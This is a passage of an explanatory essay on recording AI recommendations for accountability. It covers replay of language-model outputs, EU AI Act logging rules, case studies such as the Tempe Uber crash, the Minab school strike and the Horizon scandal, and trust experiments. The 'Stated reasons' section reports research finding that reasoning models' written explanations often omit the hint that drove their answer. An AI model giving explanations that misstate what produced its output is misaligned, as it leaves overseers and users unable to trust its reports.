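A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this happens without notice, so a user can't tell which requests shared a batch with hers. Using the same random seed doesn't keep the order of the additions the same, because the seed only controls the random choice between tokens.

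Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that one run favoured "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another favoured "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Everything after that token can differ. They tested four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with each model always choosing the most probable token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. When the computer used 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits than 16-bit ones, the variation disappeared on this test, though a little remained on some others.

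An investigator of the flood would probably rerun the model on a quiet server, but the officer received her recommendation during a storm, when many other people may have been using the same service. If the developer rents the language model from another company, the model may also have changed, because cloud providers can replace a model without changing its name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). The log should therefore identify the exact release, if the provider discloses it.

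Exact replay is possible, but it is slower. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a solvable engineering problem, and discusses a method that slows down only the requests that need it. However, Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics chip or software version may still change the numbers. A city that wants exact replay therefore has to record which chip and software version it used, and perhaps keep an old machine.

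Inexact replay is still useful. If 990 of 1,000 reruns produce "do not evacuate", the officer received the system's normal answer to those inputs, and the developer could have discovered it by testing. If only 10 do, she received a rare answer that a reasonable test might have missed. In both cases, the stored output and the image of the screen are still needed as evidence, because a replay can't show what she saw.

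### Stated reasons

Suppose the screen also showed an explanation, "The upstream level is steady", and the log recorded it. An auditor may take this as the reason for the recommendation. That is risky with a language model, because the model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rates may be higher or lower for a system the city buys today, but the results show that a plausible chain of reasoning can leave out something that determined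 the answer. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, small rounding differences early in a text could lead to quite different chains of reasoning, so a rerun may give a different explanation from the one in the log.

Rerunning the system with a rising river level, as the developer might do in its defence, is a better test of what influenced the recommendation than the logged explanation. If the recommendation changes in most reruns, the river level influenced it, regardless of the explanation. The logged explanation still matters because the officer read it and may have relied on it.

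An investigator should be similarly cautious about her stated reason, because she gave it in a hurry and may have expected her managers to read it. Nobody can rerun her decision, so the investigator has to compare the reason with other evidence, such as a recording of the radio traffic.

### What the AI Act and the draft standards require

The AI Act requires much less than the entry for the riverside district contains. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists the specific data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs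 must include the period of use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

So even if the flood model counted as high-risk, which is doubtful, its log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without identifying the officer. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly makes up for this by requiring the deployer to assign competent overseers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation chart is poor evidence of compliance. It recommends naming a reviewer and specifying what that person may decide, when to intervene and whom to escalate to. Those details establish who should have been watching on a given night, but only a log entry can show what that person did.

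Article 26 also requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers have the same minimum period, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and a reason the officer types in may not count as automatically generated. Under the new Product Liability Directive, victims have three years to sue from when they know or should know of the damage, the defect and the liable party, so a city that deleted its logs after six months could lose its best evidence.

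Data protection law can change the minimum period for keeping logs. The appliedAI Institute advises keeping them for the longer period if another law also applies, but the Act allows other laws to provide "otherwise", which could also mean a shorter period for personal data.

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one was out for comment. The catalogue lists their European publication dates as 14 June and 30 May 2027. If the committees keep to these dates, providers will have about half a year before the postponed duties apply. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose is presumed to comply with the Act.

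The ISO/IEC draft has three kinds of trigger for logging: normal operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information to record. Most of it concerns errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. This list suits the flood case badly because the software worked as designed and no error message appeared. The draft also gives a "user override event" as an example of what to log. The officer accepted the recommendation, so a developer who logged overrides but not acceptances would have no record of her decision.

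CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system functioned, so that the provider or a regulator can verify that it worked as approved and within its intended purpose. This definition covers only the system. Human oversight has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN's draft also goes beyond the six-month minimum for storing logs. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for its logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

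### Black boxes for robots and cars

Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

New cars in the European Union already have to carry a simpler device, the event data recorder. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires it to record data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems from shortly before a collision until shortly after it. Drivers can't switch it off, and it must protect the data against manipulation. Unlike Article 12, the regulation specifies which kinds of data to record, which is easier for cars because they crash in broadly similar ways.

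A collision triggers a car's recorder to keep the data from the relevant seconds. A wrong decision to leave people at home triggers nothing, and by the time the flood water arrived, the useful data were more than three hours old. The continuous recording that Winfield and Jirotka propose therefore suits the flood case better.

The two devices also differ from a recommendation log in purpose. EU law forbids the car's recorder from storing anything that could identify the vehicle or its owner, because authorities are to use the data for research and accident analysis. A recommendation log must identify the operator to help assign responsibility. The ethical black box mainly covers the machine. Airliners carry a second device to record the crew, the cockpit voice recorder, which captures their speech and radio traffic. The city's nearest equivalent would be a recording of the emergency radio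 channel, timed by the same clock as the recommendation log. An investigator could then hear whether the fire crew's message was audible in the control room, but not whether the officer was listening.

### Storage, working time and privacy

Storage would cost the city almost nothing. If ten duty officers each receive 200 recommendations a year, and each entry takes 5 kilobytes for text and 500 kilobytes for the image, the year's records come to about 1 gigabyte, which fits on a phone. A language-model service that produces a million answers a day, at 10 kilobytes each, would fill about 3.7 terabytes a year without images. Storing that is still affordable, but nobody could read it all, so Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that search the records and flag anomalies automatically.

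Logging can also slow down the system, as the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges. The draft requires developers to specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. A bank might reasonably stop an AI system that can no longer keep records. A flood service should probably keep issuing recommendations and alert someone, since a missing recommendation could be more dangerous than a missing log entry.

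The officer's time is the scarcest resource. If typing a reason takes 30 seconds and a storm produces recommendations for 40 districts, she spends 20 minutes typing on the night when she has the least time to spare. Choosing from a menu of four or five reasons would take a few seconds, but the answers would be less informative. The city should ask for a reason for acceptances as well as rejections, because otherwise accepting a recommendation is less work than rejecting it.

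A log like this also records an employee's work in detail, including how quickly she answers at four in the morning. In a hospital it would also contain patient data. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible, recording who looks at the log, and not treating it as permission to monitor staff. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Whether a log changes how staff behave needs separate evidence.

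Deleting a name from an old entry for privacy would break every later code in the hash chain. The city can avoid this by keeping names in a separate file and putting only their hashes in the chain. If it later deletes the file, the chain still passes every check. A plain hash is weak protection, because anyone with a staff list could hash all ten officers' names and see which one matches. To prevent this, the system can add a long random number to each name before hashing it, and keep that number in the separate file.

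Once the city deletes the file, the log can no longer show who accepted the recommendation. The city therefore has to weigh the officer's interest in having it deleted against the three years in which a resident may sue. But the officer may also want the file kept, if it is her only proof that the screen showed 6% and not 60%.

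## What have records shown after real failures?

No published case appears to exist in which a court used a log to reconstruct a person's decision to accept a wrong AI recommendation. Medicine is a likely source of such a case, but no court seems to have ruled yet on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. The closest examples are four other failures, of which only the strike on an Iranian school seems to have involved an AI recommendation.

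| Failure | Software | What it did | Who held the main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Uber's automated driving system | Drove a test car | Uber |
| Florida Keys, 2019 | Tesla's Autopilot | Steered a customer's car and controlled its speed | Tesla |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | Maven, a military targeting system with AI | Recommended targets, according to unnamed officials | The US military |
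| British post offices, from 1999 | Horizon, accounting software without AI | Calculated how much cash each branch should hold | Fujitsu and the Post Office |

### Tempe: a car and the person watching it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car drove itself and gave its operator nothing to accept or reject. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera in the cabin:

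| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
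| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when she turned the wheel | Began to steer left |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely met such people.

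The operator said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show no touches in the last 19 minutes before the crash. The cabin video shows her putting a phone in the console before the drive and looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Records from a streaming company show that her account played a television show throughout the trip. The camera could not see the phone during the drive, and the streaming data can't show whether she was watching, but together the records make her version of events unlikely.

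Video from the same camera was also evidence against Uber. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy from such videos, so it knew about the problem. But managers seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's. On her first lap of the route that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

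Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

Uber supplied most of this data and prepared the playback of the crash, which would have been a weakness if investigators had had no other source. But they compared Uber's figures for the car's movements with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. The streaming records came from a company with no stake in the crash.

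The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether to bring charges, and in 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

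The operator deserved some of the blame, because she could see the pedestrian clearly from 350 feet away and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Even so, the outcome fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone fairly well. The agency called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. We can't determine from the data how long an employer may expect one person to stay alert in a car that nearly always drives without her help.

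### Benavides: data that only the defendant had

The Florida case also concerns automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his car home with Autopilot switched on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

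McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and this was central to Tesla's defence. The dispute over evidence was about another file, a snapshot of the crash with video and sensor data. According to evidence at the trial, the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' side for years that it could not find the file. A specialist working for them eventually recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not deliberately hidden anything.

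Whatever the reason for it, the file's absence would have helped Tesla. Without the file, jurors would have known a good deal about the driver's speed and use of the pedals, but less about what the car had detected before the crash. To get that information, the victims needed a specialist, a lawsuit and a computer that had survived the crash.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The data could show that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and wasn't looking at the road, but the jurors had to judge how far Tesla had encouraged him to trust the car.

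Tesla has appealed. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Most recently, on 9 November, Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

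The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the $243 million award against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the award to roughly $170 million.

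### Minab: an unpublished investigation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, though counts differ slightly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

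Admiral Brad Cooper, the US military's regional commander, confirmed in March that the military had used AI in the campaign. Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, a Turkish report, describes a Pentagon official's sworn statement of 15 June about Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence for commanders. The official said Maven used the language model Grok and helped the military direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Neither statement establishes what AI contributed to the choice of the school.

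The main source on how an Iranian school came to be targeted is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said the military's records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets. According to them, Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day.

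Commercial satellite images support part of this account. By 2017, walls separated the school from the neighbouring base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. As with the fire crew's radio message in the flood, someone had the right information, but it never reached the people making the decision.

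The officials also described weak human checks. Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and one person said it had already found some. Such a check was therefore feasible, but that doesn't prove Palantir had a duty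 to provide it earlier.

Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* (Manson and Chang) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said the company had no access to that information. He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle had been followed at Minab. He may be right, but Anthropic can't confirm this without seeing how the military used its model. Nobody has published who approved the strike or what that person saw.

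It isn't even clear why the site was on the list. The Bloomberg account points to the old classification. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission says the US relied on intelligence that a senior commander was there and did not verify it properly. Both could be true, but an outdated classification is a failure by those who maintain the database, while an unverified report about a commander is a failure by whoever acted on it. A dated entry giving the reason for choosing the target would help distinguish between these failures.

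If such an entry exists, the US military has it. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Cooper's command would investigate the strike (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). This gives the investigator some independence, but the general still works for the department under suspicion. The inquiry also involves Hegseth's own decisions, since he had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm.

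Officials told Bloomberg that the report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. It had released no findings by 26 November, as O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

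A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could delay the deadline by leaving the investigation open. President Trump said in July, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." The officials said some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the US was responsible.

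### Horizon: a record that was wrong

In the British Post Office scandal, the Post Office had plenty of records, and courts believed them. From 1999, it introduced Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash should be in the till. If the cash fell short, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, including some cases brought by other prosecutors.

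A fault at the Dalmellington branch in 2015 shows how Horizon could create a debt. The sub-postmaster was transferring £8,000 in cash to a second site. The screen didn't close properly, and each further key press recorded the transfer again, so Horizon showed that the site had received £32,000 instead of £8,000. This left the accounts £24,000 short, although nobody had taken any money. A hash chain would not have caught the error, because it only detects changes made after a record is written.

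In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

A sub-postmaster had little chance of proving any of this alone. Fujitsu kept the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office often didn't request the data or didn't pass it on to the defence. English criminal courts also presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and that evidence was mostly in Fujitsu's files. This presumption helped the party that controlled the records, whereas the EU's new rule presumes a defect when a defendant withholds them.

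In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. For about two decades, sub-postmasters had been held responsible even though they had the least access to the evidence. Many had lost their homes or savings, and some had been to prison. The Post Office and the government have paid compensation, and since 2020 police have been investigating possible crimes by people involved in the prosecutions.

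### Sequence, version and a fair chance to object

Investigators established the order and timing of events well when they could compare records from different sources. In Tempe, they found that the system's alert came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help the operator, and that she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Knowing the software version also let Uber test whether a later one would have avoided the Tempe crash. It ran the scene through software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Better software could therefore have prevented the death, but whether Uber should have used the older version on a public road depends on what risk was acceptable. The version mattered in *Bates* too. The court found that the original Horizon software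 was not remotely robust, that its 2010 successor was only slightly better and still had many bugs, and that only the version introduced from 2017 was far more robust. There was therefore more reason to suspect the software when a shortfall dated from 2005 or 2015 than when it dated from 2018.

It is harder to tell from a record whether someone had a fair chance to object. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to accept Horizon's figure before the branch could keep trading. For much of the system's life, the screen had no button for disputing it. She could call a helpline, but the accounts would still show that she had accepted the figure. The Post Office could then treat her acceptance as an admission that the money was missing. Sterz and colleagues would call this a pseudo-option. To recognise it, an investigator would have to look at the screen and the branch's rules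 as well as the log.

The same problem would arise with a record of human approval at Minab. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at the school's file, because staff prepared the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once. The times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file would show that. But a reviewer would also have needed current information to have a fair chance of catching the mistake. Someone who spent ten minutes on a file with the old classification might well have approved the strike. A reviewer who saw a recent photograph of the playground could have stopped it within a minute.

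## Does logging every recommendation make staff trust the system more?

In the disaster-warning pilot that Lim describes, municipal staff worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation. In response, the system was set up to log each recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

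The system, Climate RADAR, combines weather, river and population data into a risk index, which language models turn into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. Its purpose is similar to that of the invented flood model, so a reliable finding about its log would be useful to the duty officer's agency.

### What the pilot measured

Lim doesn't say how many staff gave the 4.4 rating, how they rated the system before logging began, or how staff who used it without a log rated it. Without a comparison, the rating doesn't show whether logging increased trust, because staff might have given the system 4.4 anyway.

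The report compares trust in whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of logging. Among 52 user-study participants, average trust was 3.38 with conventional tools and 4.41 with Climate RADAR, a difference of 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.32). The share of people who took the recommended protective action also rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, the typical response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes, and people found the task less demanding. Any of these improvements could make them trust a system more.

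Lim doesn't explain how the two figures are related, so the 4.4 for staff might even be the 4.41 from this comparison, rounded. The effect size is also odd. Lim reports a Cohen's *d* of 0.69, which, like Hedges' *g*, is the difference divided by the typical spread. A difference of 1.03 would then imply a spread of about 1.5 points, which is very wide for a five-point scale when one of the averages is 4.41.

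An ablation tests a component by removing it and seeing what changes. Lim lists ablations of the risk model, the guardrails that check the language model's output, and the software that turns recommendations into actions. None removes only the log, and the measures listed for these tests don't include trust.

Staff may also have seen some of the logged information while they worked. The system was designed to pass cases to a municipal operator when it was too uncertain, with the model version, data sources and uncertainty attached. An operator who finds this information helpful may trust the system more because she can see it, whether or not anyone stores it.

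### Is auditability a condition of adoption?

Lim also claims more broadly that auditability and assignable responsibility are prerequisites for adopting AI in safety-critical settings, citing three works. In the most relevant, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), Winfield and Jirotka argue that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine accidents thoroughly and in public, and that robots and AI systems need something similar, including a flight recorder. This is a reasonable argument about public trust, but they did not test whether employees trust a system more when it keeps records, or whether organisations refuse to buy systems that don't.

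The other two works concern different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses five technical causes of accidents. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases. The paper lists transparency and policy as related topics outside its scope, and says that systems that only output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents over 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. For instance, a model might have to decide whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a good reason not to walk it now.

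Organisations can adopt systems that their users cannot audit. The Post Office used Horizon for two decades although sub-postmasters could not check its figures. Auditability may still be a sensible condition to impose.

### Four things a log might change

If the city starts logging every flood recommendation, the duty officer might see where each one came from, or feel reassured that she can look it up later. She might also expect her manager to judge her by the log, or count on it to protect her if the model is wrong. Each of these effects could raise or lower her trust in the system. The best recent experiments test the first, seeing where an output came from.

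### Seeing the provenance

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each researcher did one task with an ordinary interface, which linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, and another with PaperTrail. PaperTrail split each answer into claims, matched them to evidence, and showed which claims had no support and what the answer had left out.

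Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail. Their average trust rating was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with the ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44). But they edited the draft about as much in both conditions, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a measure where 1 means no edits. This difference was not significant.

Time pressure may explain part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they found PaperTrail harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The study measured reliance by counting changed words, not corrected errors, so someone who checked a sentence and found it accurate would look the same as someone who never checked. The ordinary interface already cited sources, so the experiment compared detailed provenance with simple provenance. The researchers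 excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had barely used the system, so the result applies to fairly engaged users.

More detail had the opposite effect on trust in a study of code review, where programmers decide whether to accept a proposed change to software. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants recommendations from GPT-4o with three levels of explanation:

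| What participants saw | Average trust (1–5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept" or "reject" only | 3.41 | 67% |
| The same, with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons, and explanations linked to particular lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Trust was highest with the most detail, but agreement was highest with the middle level. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in trust between the least and most detailed levels and the difference in agreement between the least detailed and middle levels remained significant. The fall in agreement from 89% at the middle level to 77% at the most detailed could therefore be chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to, and every participant who questioned the AI's reasoning had seen the most detailed version. A faulty shuffling procedure also paired some code changes with some levels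 more often than others, so differences between the code changes may have affected the results.

The two studies' results may differ because provenance can reveal strengths or weaknesses. PaperTrail flagged unsupported claims, which are a good reason to trust a model less. In the code review study, every recommendation matched what the software project had decided, so explanations had no wrong advice to expose. If the flood screen had shown "upstream gauge unchanged for 150 minutes", the officer should have trusted that recommendation less, and the city should have counted this as a success.

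In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants each saw eight factual claims with an AI verdict, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on, then either use the verdict or ask for more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than the AI's verdict, its explanation or its stated certainty.

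Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. It suggests that people who distrust a system check it more. Participants with lower trust used the evidence more often (a correlation of −0.29), and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking may also lower trust, because someone who finds that a document contradicts the AI has reason to give it a lower rating.

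The documents had no named sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. A provenance display could mislead people in a similar way. "2.31 m, received 02:09" looks precise and current, and an officer could easily find a frozen reading more convincing because it comes with a time.

### Being able to check later

A log that staff can check later gives the officer no new information about the river tonight. It might still reassure her, even if she never opens it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to an AI system's sources. In their own study, where the documents were in the same window as the task, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Staff will probably open a log in a separate system, behind another password, less often than people opened those links or documents.

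Logging may be more useful as a source of feedback. If the agency and its officers compared last month's recommendations with what the river did, the officers could learn when the model tends to fail. Their trust might then rise for some districts and fall for others. None of the experiments above tested this, and an average trust score could easily hide these changes.

### Expecting to be judged

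Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, studied whether people check automation more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors, both when the aid missed a problem and when it gave a wrong instruction. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit.

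The result supports keeping a log, provided managers use it to ask about accuracy. The flood log also records that the officer had the page open for 70 seconds. If her manager uses it mainly to ask why she took so long, she has a reason to spend less time checking.

The effect on professionals is less certain. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so announcing the new log in a memo is unlikely to be enough.

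Staff may also judge a recommendation differently if they know what the reviewer thinks. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to explain a decision. People were most self-critical when they knew about the review beforehand, didn't know what the reviewer wanted to hear, and expected to be asked how they had decided, not just about the result. When people know the reviewer's opinion, they tend to move towards it. An officer whose managers have praised the flood model all year may therefore agree with it to avoid trouble.

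Monitoring can also have drawbacks without improving the work. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it was associated with more stress. Workers had better attitudes to monitoring when employers were open about it and intruded less. Much of this research concerns ordinary jobs rather than rare emergencies, so it is weak evidence about whether an officer would catch a frozen gauge. But it does give reason to doubt that people work better because someone keeps a record.

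Some radiologists already work with something like a recommendation log. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a finding. They write that this slows radiologists down and creates resentment, but they cite no measurements. Their concern is plausible because radiologists who disagree with the AI have to do the extra work and also have reason to fear how a jury would interpret a stored AI finding. Two large Chinese surveys in their review found opposite relationships between AI use and burnout, and neither isolated the effect of keeping a record.

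### Being protected by the record

The same log can help the officer by proving what her screen showed. She might then be more willing to use the model because she expects fair treatment if it turns out to be wrong, even if she doesn't think it is more accurate. Of all the mechanisms, this one best fits the worry that Lim's staff expressed.

Airlines have had to persuade pilots to accept much more detailed records. Many routinely analyse data from ordinary flights for patterns such as landings that are too fast. Under its own regulations, the US Federal Aviation Administration cannot use data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines commonly let only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, link the data to a particular crew. If a pilot lands too fast, a colleague may phone her, but her managers see only the overall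 pattern.

Denmark shows how much such rules can matter when people report their own mistakes. In *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*, Nørbjerg describes a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did so from punishment. The air traffic control company Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. A 65-fold rise in actual incidents is implausible, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. But the law made reporting compulsory and removed the penalties at the same time, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

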